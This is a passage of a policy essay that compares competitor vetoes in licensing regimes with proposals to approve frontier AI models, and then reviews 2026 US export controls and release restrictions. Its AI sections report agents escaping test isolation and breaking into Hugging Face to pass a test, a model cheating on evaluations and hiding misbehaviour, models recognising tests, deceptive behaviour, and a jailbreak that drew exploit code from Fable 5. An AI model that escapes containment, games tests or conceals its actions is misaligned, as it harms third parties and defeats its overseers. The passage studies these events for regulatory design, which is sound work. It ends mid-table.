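The court stopped Kentucky from applying the protest procedure to movers, though the state could still check whether they were fit. *Competitor's Veto* (2021), a report by Pacific Legal Foundation, which represented Bruner, argues that denials in such systems have nothing to do with applicants' qualifications. But the ruling is narrow because it depended on a precedent from the federal appeals court that covers Kentucky, which held that protecting firms from competition is not by itself a legitimate purpose. Another appeals court has disagreed, and in 2022 the court that covers Kentucky upheld the state's certificate-of-need law for home health care.

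### Hospitals and certificates of need

Health care has the most extensive certificate-of-need laws. New York passed the first in 1964, and Congress pushed other states to follow in the 1970s. Insurers and the government then mostly paid hospitals whatever their care cost, so a hospital could add unnecessary beds and pass on the expense. Lawmakers hoped to prevent this. Medicare began paying hospitals fixed amounts per case in 1983, and Congress dropped its support for the laws in 1986. As of January 2024, 35 states and the District of Columbia still had them.

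Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) review the evidence in *What are the Impacts of Certificate-of-Need Laws?*, which was funded by the Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members have a stake in these laws. Only six of the 38 states they examine bar outsiders, including competitors, from intervening in an application. In data they cite on Kentucky applications from 2019 to 2023 that went through formal review, the state denied 57 percent of opposed applications and 16 percent of unopposed ones. Decisions took an average of 10.2 months with opposition and 5.4 months without. Competitors may choose to oppose weaker or more complicated applications, so opposition may not explain all of these differences.

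Denial rates also exclude applicants who give up. In West Virginia, officials denied only 4 percent of applications, but applicants withdrew another 17 percent because competitors opposed them.

Most studies find that the laws reduce the number of providers. Courtemanche and Garuccio put particular weight on a study of six states that stopped requiring certificates for outpatient surgery centers. The number of centers per person rose by more than 40 percent, and by more than 90 percent in rural areas. Most of the evidence also suggests that the laws limit hospital beds, which was one of their original purposes. They can also stop existing hospitals from expanding.

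There is much less evidence that they raise prices. Courtemanche and Garuccio found little sign of higher prices or hospital profits, although a hospital with fewer competitors should be able to charge more. Government programs set many hospital prices and insurers negotiate others, which may limit this advantage. Prices and profits are also hard to measure, so researchers could have missed a real effect.

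Findings on how certificate-of-need laws affect quality vary by type of care. For procedures that only hospitals perform, such as heart surgery, studies mostly found no effect or worse quality in states with these laws. For outpatient procedures and hospice care, most estimates linked the laws to better quality, perhaps because officials screen out unsafe new providers. For nursing homes, Fayissa, Alsaif and colleagues (2020), in *Certificate-Of-Need Regulation and Healthcare Service Quality*, estimated that professional inspectors' scores were 18 to 24 percent lower in states with the laws.

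Reviewers disagree about what the evidence as a whole shows. Matthew Mitchell (2025), in *Certificate-of-Need laws in healthcare*, examined 128 papers and called the evidence that the laws fail "overwhelming". Conover and Bailey (2020), in *Certificate of need laws*, estimated that costs exceeded benefits by 8 percent, or about $302 million a year, but stressed the estimate's uncertainty. Of the studies they found on deaths, three had results in the laws' favor, three had results against them, and five found no effect. Many of the older studies only compared states with and without the laws, and those states differ in many other ways.

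Supporters now defend the laws less as a way to avoid duplicate services and more as a way to protect hospitals that must treat emergency patients who can't pay. A surgery center that takes only profitable patients could take away the income that covers such a hospital's losses. That is plausible, but Courtemanche and Garuccio found almost no research on whether the laws prevent hospitals from closing. Even if a state has good reason to limit the number of surgery centers, its health department can count them and examine hospital finances itself. The department may need data from existing hospitals, but that doesn't justify letting them prolong the case.

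### North Carolina's dental board

In the certificate-of-need cases, a state official at least made the final decision, but licensing boards often consist largely of people who practice the trade they regulate. Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board were practicing dentists elected by other dentists. When people without dental licenses began offering cheap teeth whitening, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the prices. The board sent at least 47 letters telling these providers or their suppliers to stop, and many left the market.

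The FTC treated this as an illegal agreement among competitors. The board replied that it was a state agency and therefore immune from federal antitrust law. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the board. It held that a board controlled by active participants in the market it regulates has immunity only when it follows a clear state policy to displace competition and the state actively supervises its conduct.

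The Court said active supervision requires a supervisor who reviews the substance of a decision, not only the procedure, and who has the power to veto or change it. The supervisor also can't be an active participant in the market. A state does not meet the requirement if it could have intervened but never reviewed the decision.

Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the board's status as a state agency should settle the matter. He also warned that courts would struggle to decide when practitioners control a board. That is a fair practical objection, but the majority's rule still lets states use dentists' expertise. A state can put dentists on the board and have an independent official review its decisions, or it can fill most seats with people who don't practice dentistry.

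The ruling covers antitrust immunity, while the Constitution separately limits the powers of private regulators. Losing immunity does not make every decision by such a board illegal. A company that merely asks officials to block a rival is usually protected from antitrust liability, unless the request is a sham. The Kentucky movers could therefore file protests with little antitrust risk, even though the protests kept newcomers out as effectively as the dentists' letters did.

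### To be heard, to delay or to block

A right to be heard means the authority must consider a firm's evidence, but the authority still makes the decision. A right to delay lets a firm keep a product off the market for a time, even if the authority would approve it today. A right to block lets the firm keep it off until the firm changes its mind or someone overrides it. A power's practical effect can differ from its legal form.

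| Power | What the law provides | Effect in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified Person's refusal | A block on one batch of the employer's own product | A block, unless another Qualified Person signs |
| Lawsuit over a listed drug patent | A delay of up to 30 months | Usually over before the generic is ready |
| Citizen petition | A hearing, with delay only to protect public health | Seldom a formal delay |
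| Refusal to sell drug samples | No special right, and since 2019 a risk of being sued | Once a possible block, now a delay that a court can end |
| Kentucky movers' protest, before 2014 | A hearing | A block in every decided case |

Kentucky's hearings became a way to block new moving companies because the law made approval depend on whether existing movers were adequate, however competent the newcomer was. The FDA must also consider petitions from rivals, but it delays an approval only if public health requires it, and most petitions fail that test.

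A delay can block a product if the newcomer runs out of money. A startup with $10 million that spends $500,000 a month can last 20 months, so a 30-month stay could end the business even if the startup would have won in court.

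## How frontier models differ from drugs and aircraft

A drug approval covers a particular drug for a particular condition, and a type certificate covers one aircraft design. Lawmakers who wanted to require approval for frontier models would have to decide what counts as the product, when its developer needs permission and what evidence is enough.

### What a license would cover

A trained model is mostly a file of numbers, called weights, that determine its behavior. When a developer hosts the model, customers send requests to the developer's computers and never receive the file. Filters on those computers may block dangerous questions or answers, and the developer chooses which tools, such as a web browser, the model can use. A license could cover the weights, the hosting, the filters, or the tools.

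| What the license covers | Closest older approval | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | An aircraft's type certificate | The same weights are more or less dangerous with different filters and tools |
| The model with its safeguards and tools | A drug sold under strict controls, such as thalidomide | The developer may often change some part of the system |
| One use | An export license for one buyer and purpose | A general-purpose model has too many uses to review one by one |
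| The developer | Boeing's authorization to sign for the FAA | A trusted company can still release a dangerous model |

The FDA is already considering how to approve particular uses. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that contain generative AI. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper rates risk by how much a device does on its own and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Many of these devices run on another company's model, so the FDA suggested letting that company give the agency confidential information directly. In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026), a lawyer compares this to a capsule maker that tells the FDA its ingredients without telling the drug company that buys the capsules.

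Reviewing uses would not prevent the worst misuse, because someone planning to attack a power grid would not apply for a license. To address that danger, it seems best to approve the model together with its safeguards and tools. A regulator would still need tests of the model without its safeguards, since someone who stole the weights could run it without the filters. OpenAI gave METR, a research organization that tests AI models, versions of GPT-5.6 Sol with and without safeguards for its evaluation (METR, 2026).

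### Changes after approval

Suppose a model without filters would give useful help with 40 percent of a set of dangerous requests, and a filter blocks 95 percent of those answers. Users then get help with 2 percent of the requests. After approval, the developer loosens the filter because it blocks too many harmless questions, and it now stops only 80 percent of the dangerous answers. The share of requests that users get help with rises fourfold, to 8 percent, although the model's weights haven't changed.

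Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, changes a model's weights. A developer might fine-tune a model to write better legal documents and accidentally make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Adding a tool can matter as much. A model that could only describe a weakness in a server may be able to exploit it once the developer lets it run code and use the internet.

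Regulators of drugs and aircraft already sort changes by importance, and an AI regulator could do the same, fully reviewing only the largest ones. But the developer would usually know most about a change and have a reason to call it minor, as Boeing did with MCAS. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says that OpenAI must revise its model reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases risk. That rule depends on OpenAI noticing the change and judging it correctly. A regulator could rely less on the developer by rerunning its own tests on the live product without warning.

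### Before training, before internal use or before release

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents, meaning they carried out long tasks by running code and using other tools without a person directing each step. Agents escaped their isolated test computers and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

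The behavior began in training. On May 12 an agent left a note for other agents in an internal software library, and by May 26 one had reached the internet without authorization. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who responded to an outage of the library in early July did not know its significance. OpenAI rebuilt the library and resumed testing. The agents were soon using a new message board, and on July 11 and 12 they broke into Hugging Face's servers while looking for a way to pass the test. About 1,200 agents were involved, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). On July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

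A regulator that reviewed models only before public release would have missed all of this, because OpenAI had no reason to apply. A regulator could not have observed the behavior before training, but it could have required stronger isolation and a rule for when to stop. *Certified Safe* proposes a pre-training permit, mainly to protect the weights from theft. To get one, a developer would have to estimate how the model's capabilities will grow and agree to security measures.

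A review just before the July tests would have had the best chance of preventing the break-in. By then the warning signs existed, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several of them. A reviewer could also have questioned the test. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

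OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to find out what the models could do, so a rule requiring proof of safety before any testing would have blocked the tests needed to provide it. The FDA avoids this problem. Before the first human trial, it asks only whether the migraine pill is safe enough to give to a few volunteers. An AI regulator could similarly ask whether the isolation would hold if a model tried to get out.

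Earlier approval has drawbacks. Officials would have to make more decisions and see more trade secrets, and *Certified Safe* warns that a company could use a model internally without telling anyone. But developers have begun reviewing models earlier. In May 2026, the risk process in OpenAI's governance framework covered released models and only some internal uses. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The reviewers work for the company or sit on its board, so this is not yet outside approval, but it shows that a developer can divide its work into stages that a regulator could use.

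### Whether the tests can support a yes or no

Frontier models have no agreed measure comparable to those used for drugs and aircraft. Researchers in a migraine trial can count how many patients are free of pain after two hours, and an airliner's equipment has to meet a numerical limit on its failure rate.

Unlike a drug, a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized that it was being tested. The problem was bigger with Claude Opus 4.6. According to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment (whether it reliably does what people intend) without substantial further experiments.

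Good test results are hard to interpret for frontier models. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tests and concealed misbehavior, and METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported this. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. METR says the usual pre-release tests cannot rule this out, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do so.

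Tests of capability have also fallen behind. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. Of the 228 tasks in the suite, METR (2026) counts 31 that take eight hours or longer, and The Decoder reports that only five take 16 hours or longer. Since May 2026, METR has warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

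For GPT-5.6 Sol, the answer depended mostly on what METR did with the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, partly because of the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgment may be sound, but an applicant could contest it more easily than a failed drug trial. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. OpenAI's review did not lead METR to change its conclusions, but METR cautioned readers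 not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Time horizons are also a poor measure of the rare failures that concern aviation regulators. If a model behaves safely in 1,000 independent tests, an evaluator can be 95 percent confident only that it fails less than about 0.3 percent of the time, because a model with that failure rate would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing every test. Showing a failure rate below one in 10 million with the same confidence would take about 30 million tests without a failure. Aircraft engineers avoid most of that testing by calculating the rate from the known failure rates of parts, but a frontier model has no equivalent parts. The estimates from testing also assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

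Some researchers and developers therefore want safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used them, but the paper calls the debate about frontier AI "nascent". In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing major training runs. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

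For now, a developer may argue that a new model is low-risk by comparing it with one it has already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that it shows no new concerning properties. This reasoning has the same weakness as the FDA's 510(k) route for medical devices, in that small differences can accumulate over several versions.

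Existing tests provide better grounds for refusing a model than for approving one. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after tests found more deception than in its predecessor and a tendency to go ahead without the user's permission. If the tests had found no such faults, the model might have been safe, or it might have recognized that it was being tested. An approval based on such evidence would be easier to defend if it covered only some customers at first and required the developer to watch for problems.

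### Recalling a model

A developer can withdraw a hosted model faster than a drug company can recall a drug from pharmacies. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic stopped access to two models on June 12, 2026, because of export restrictions, and restored it on July 1. Switching off a model stops it from helping with further cyberattacks, though it does not undo those it has already helped with.

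Nobody can recall an open-weight model, because deleting one copy of its weights leaves all the others. A dangerous drug is easier to recover because each bottle seized reduces the amount in circulation. In 1937, after the first deaths from the medicine that led to the 1938 drug law, the FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to trace the shipments. They retrieved the remaining 234 gallons, but more than 100 people had died, according to *Certified Safe*.

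Wrongly approving a model does more lasting harm when its weights are public, because the developer cannot recall them, and this justifies a stricter standard. A regulator could require a developer to host a model for some months before publishing it, so that problems appear while recall is still possible. This would delay researchers and small companies that want to run the model on their own computers, and it would not bind developers in other countries. OpenAI, which competes with the publishers of open models, expects some open models to match the capabilities seen in the Hugging Face incident soon.

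### Review clocks and release dates

If Claude Opus 4.6 had entered the FDA's standard 10-month review in February 2026, the review would end in December. By the end of September, Anthropic had followed it with Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5. A developer that finished a new version every two months would have five under review at once.

METR says one of its time-horizon evaluations takes at least one to two weeks, which would fit within the 30 days in the voluntary federal order. But that is only one set of tests, and METR lacks the capacity to run it on every important model. Its page listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a measurement. A legal deadline would not give evaluators more staff or longer test tasks.

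The pace of releases is partly the developers' choice, however. OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, and thezvi argued that the cycle had become too fast and that people could skip a version without much loss. OpenAI acknowledges that its new safety requirements slow its releases. A slow review might also lead developers to combine several small updates into a large one. They would then submit fewer applications, but each new model would differ more from the last approved one, which would weaken any argument based on comparing the two.

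### Carpenter and Ezell, and a reply from supporters of licensing

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell warned against simply copying drug regulation, partly because the product is hard to define. They also discussed how hard it is to list everything a developer should have to prove about a model. Unlike a pill with a label, a frontier model has no single claim to test, and a list based on known dangers could omit a new one.

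*Certified Safe*, published the same year, accepts that the points on this list are a serious problem but still favors approval, with aircraft certification as its main example. The regulator and developer would write the requirements together during training, then agree on an experiment for each one. The paper argues that AI development already has stages where a regulator could step in, that few models are powerful enough to need review, and that approval would give developers a reason to share safety information they now keep private. Events since 2024 have changed the strength of several premises in this debate.

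- Defining the product is still hard, but the FDA's idea of a confidential file for the underlying model, separate from the device built on it, is a partial answer.
- The list of requirements is still missing. OpenAI has published initial guidelines for one, and the Hugging Face incident showed that it should cover agents that cooperate without authorization.
- The stages of development are less separate than *Certified Safe* assumed. The behavior behind the break-in arose during training and caused harm during testing.
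- The number of models to review may be harder to keep small. *Certified Safe* would select them by the computing power used in training, but it notes that a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. A fixed threshold could miss a dangerous model that was cheap to train.
- *Certified Safe* expected competition to push developers into releasing models too early. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against the strongest form of that claim, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model would not have been good for users anyway.

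The aviation comparison was also weaker than it looked in 2024. *Certified Safe* cites only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That count excludes the two 737 MAX crashes because foreign airlines operated the planes.

A model has now caused harm before release, which strengthens the case for some outside check but weakens the case for a single approval at release.

### What carries over from each regime

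An AI regulator could follow drug regulation in requiring permission before risky experiments. It could also reanalyze a company's raw data, as the FDA does, which would require access to full records of test runs and the model's written reasoning. Fixed endpoints and a 10-month review deadline would work poorly for AI, because nobody has agreed on what to measure and models change too often.

A regulator could adopt several practices from aviation: requirements agreed in advance, review of significant changes, a duty to disclose safety-critical information, and investigation by outsiders. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR urged developers to log incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones or at least review the findings, The Decoder reports. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate, but only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune (2026),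 although the behavior had begun in May. Aviation's numerical failure targets can't yet be applied to frontier models. As with MCAS, delegating sign-off to the developer's employees would be risky because much of a frontier model's behavior is new and the tests rest on unproven assumptions.

Under export licensing, a government can approve a product for some customers and not others, attach conditions, and stop sales at once. The same approach suits hosted models, because the developer can check who its customers are and cut off those who break the conditions, but it does not suit open-weight models, because anyone who has the file can pass it on.

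## Control of US frontier model releases in 2026

No US statute requires a developer to get permission before releasing an AI model. Yet between April and July 2026, federal officials opposed wider access to one model, forced two others off the market for more than two weeks and persuaded OpenAI to stagger the release of a fourth. They relied on private requests and export control law.

### The objection to wider access to Mythos

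Anthropic announced Mythos in early April and gave it only to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing. Later that month it planned to add about 70 more organizations. On April 29 an administration official said the White House had told Anthropic that it disagreed with the plan, according to Lowenkron and Anderson in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) gives the number as 120, apparently the total number of organizations after the expansion. The White House objected over security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

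The official described a disagreement, not an order, and no law required Anthropic to give in. But the company had other reasons to care about the government's opinion, so it may have treated the objection as more than advice. After Anthropic refused to give the military unconditional use of its software, the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk" and told military contractors to stop using the software in their military work. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court while other agencies were asking whether they could use Mythos.

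The government also expanded its own testing in early May, when the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)). Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements.

### The text of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on June 2. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the National Security Agency) and the Department of Homeland Security until August 1 to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role.

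The order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models to designate as covered frontier models and sets no threshold for that decision. A designation imposes no duties. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government early access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will receive it before everyone else.

According to the text in the Federal Register, the government's early access period of up to 30 days ends when the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. News reports often describe the access as up to 30 days before release. For example, if a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on March 31 and to everyone on May 15, the government's access could begin on March 1, 75 days before public release. The order sets no limit on the time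 between the partners' access and public release.

The choice of partners also matters commercially, because a bank that gets the model six weeks early can find weaknesses in its own software before its competitors can check theirs. The order's stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but it includes no method for choosing between two banks that both want access.

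Section 3(c) prevents officials from using section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing, but it does not ban such licensing outright. Section 5 preserves the powers that other laws give federal departments, including the Export Control Reform Act, which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

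At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the kind that had stopped Nvidia's chip sales. Anthropic could apply for a license to serve foreign users, but it could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

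The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

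Anthropic then worked with the government and Amazon on a fix. It trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though the filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. On June 26 the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to customers on July 1. The controls had begun three days after the public release and lasted 18 days. These dates come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

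Lutnick's withdrawal notice cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to major new models and their safeguards, staff to work with government evaluators, and computing power for government research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation. But Anthropic was negotiating under pressure because its main product was off the market, even if it would have agreed to most of these terms anyway.

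### The government's security case

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 contained the same model behind filters. If someone found a broad way around those filters, known as a universal jailbreak, anyone with an account could use the model's hacking abilities against a hospital or a power company. Anthropic had said publicly that someone would probably find one eventually.

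On June 12 officials knew of one bypass but could not be sure how far it reached. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents an export lawyer's case for acting first. The lawyer argues that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and that a fast suspension prevents a harmful transfer while experts examine the evidence. Because Anthropic hosted the models, the government could also reverse the suspension within weeks, but it could not have undone the effects of a successful cyberattack.

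One official gave Axios another reason for wanting time, saying that the models should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, which might take a few weeks. The official also said that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. The June 2 order gave agencies until July 2 to take several steps on cyber defense, and the controls ended two days before that deadline. The timing is consistent with both the official's account and Anthropic's, in which the controls ended because of the new filter.

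The evidence about the bypass is the weakest part of the case. Anthropic says at least eight other models could produce the same demonstration, including some of its own older and smaller ones. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to limit attackers. Anthropic ran those comparisons and had an interest in the result, but others can repeat them with the models still on sale. The directive also took Mythos 5 away from organizations using it to defend their systems. A narrower order might have left the models available and given Anthropic a few days to block the reported technique.

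### The legal basis and the objections to it

In his letter, Lutnick cited section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. He also cited section 744.22 of the export regulations. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, that regulation concerns military-intelligence uses by users from particular countries, such as Russia and China, whereas the directive covered foreigners from all countries. A programmer in Canada, for example, lost access. The essay adds that the letter did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible.

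The government could answer that the statute is broader than the regulation. It would then have to show that Fable 5 fell within the statute's category of technologies, and that letting someone use a hosted model counts as exporting it, even though the customer never receives the weights. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export control law unprecedented because the letter regulated mere use of the model. The practical argument for the government's reading is that an attacker needs only the model's answers and can do without the weights.

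The digital rights group EFF objects on free-speech grounds. In the 1990s it challenged export controls on encryption software, and courts recognized that the First Amendment protects computer code because code communicates ideas. EFF thinks restricting AI models repeats the mistake of those export controls, though it concedes that the models raise new questions. The comparison seems strongest for developers of open-weight models, who publish their work much as the encryption programmers wanted to. It is weaker for a hosted service, where the government might argue that it is restricting what a tool does rather than what anyone says, but customers could still argue that the ban cut them off from information.

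This argument matters in practice because export law leaves a company few other grounds to sue. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the government withdrew the controls, so the dispute ended without settling the limits of the power.

Anthropic also did not get the notice of reasons and the chance to appeal that follow an ordinary license denial, because the letter came before any license application. It could have applied and appealed a refusal, but the average license decision in 2025 took more than three times as long as the controls lasted. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, reported that House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick on June 18 to ask for the directive's legal justification.

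Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* similarly argues that a licensing regime may be necessary, but that this was the worst version of one because officials acted after release and without agreed thresholds. Bills before Congress would set up a more formal process.

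### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On June 24, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the company's next model, GPT-5.6, with Lutnick, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI released the model on June 26, two weeks after the directive, but only to a small group of partners. It said the government had requested the limited release.

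Accounts differ on how much control officials had over which companies got access. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved about 20 companies. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), citing OpenAI, wrote in Fortune that the government had to clear customers before they got access. OpenAI's written announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), states only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, and does not specify whether officials could reject a partner.

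OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected to it, writing that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 the company announced a public launch for July 9, so the limited preview would last 13 days.

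Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as the administration giving OpenAI a green light. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing of releases was entirely up to the companies. The official was right about the June order, which created no duty to wait. But OpenAI had just seen the government take Anthropic's competing models off the market, so it had good reason to expect trouble if it refused. The threat may not fully explain OpenAI's cooperation, since a source told Axios that the company had been working with officials on the release before Anthropic's models went offline.

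### The framework that the White House did not publish

A White House official said on August 3 that the government had completed the framework by its deadline, but would not describe its contents or say who had seen it (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). Staff went over it with companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration planned to show the details only to participating companies. The AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among them.

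The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News, and on October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). No later publication is known. The order lists topics the framework should cover, including confidentiality, protection against leaks by insiders, and rules for the government's early access. Outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, how officials choose trusted partners, or whether a foreign government can be one.

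The order classifies the benchmarking process for good reason. A developer that knew the exact cyber tests could train its model to do badly on them and avoid designation, and an attacker could learn what the government considers dangerous. But the order does not require secrecy for the rest. Officials could publish the steps, the time limits and the standard for choosing partners without revealing any test questions.

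### Fairness between developers

The companies in the August meetings can plan their next models and release dates around the framework, while startups that were not invited have to guess what it contains. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published. Nvidia, whose chief executive favors open-source AI, did attend, and sources told Axios that the participants discussed open models. Open developers therefore had an ally at the meetings, but Nvidia's interests as a chipmaker may differ from those of a small company that publishes its weights.

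Just Security says it is unclear why officials singled out Anthropic's models, and contrasts the directive with the administration's earlier "hands off" approach to exporting AI models. Transformer says the Pentagon dispute makes it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked.

The request to OpenAI is evidence against pure retaliation, because a company without that history also had to limit a release. But OpenAI negotiated a 13-day preview before its public launch, while Anthropic lost a product it was already selling. One explanation other than retaliation is that OpenAI cooperated beforehand, whereas Anthropic reportedly declined to pause. Another is that officials learned of the jailbreak only after Fable 5 was on the market. Written reasons for each decision would make it possible to compare these explanations with retaliation.

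Both companies have asked for a more regular process. OpenAI said it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases, and Altman told employees that the company would seek a more sustainable approach with others in the industry. Anthropic wants rules "applied equally across frontier model developers". A single process would stop officials from setting new terms for each company, but it could still favor the companies that helped write it. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create a competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

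Anthropic has also started drafting a common way to rate jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each one on four points:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone could discover it

The Amazon technique would probably score low on the first point if Anthropic's comparisons are right. An agreed scale would have given officials and the company something specific to debate on June 12. An independent party would need to do the scoring for the scale to be a sound basis for government action, because a developer benefits from low scores for its own model and a rival may benefit from high ones.

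### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The companies agreed to four layers of control. Technical controls should monitor models during training and use, and stop them from hacking into other systems. An internal team should check that those controls work, and an outside auditor should check them again. An independent committee of the board should review the audits and make management fix any problems.

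The agreement is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". It gives the government no say over individual releases, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty under its terms, unlike a broker that breaks FINRA's rules. The agreement may still have some effect, because directors would find an auditor's written warning hard to ignore, and an injured person's lawyer could later use the warning as evidence that the company knew of a danger.

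At a meeting on December 3, administration officials and the companies set dates for several steps.

| Date | What the companies committed to |
|---|---|
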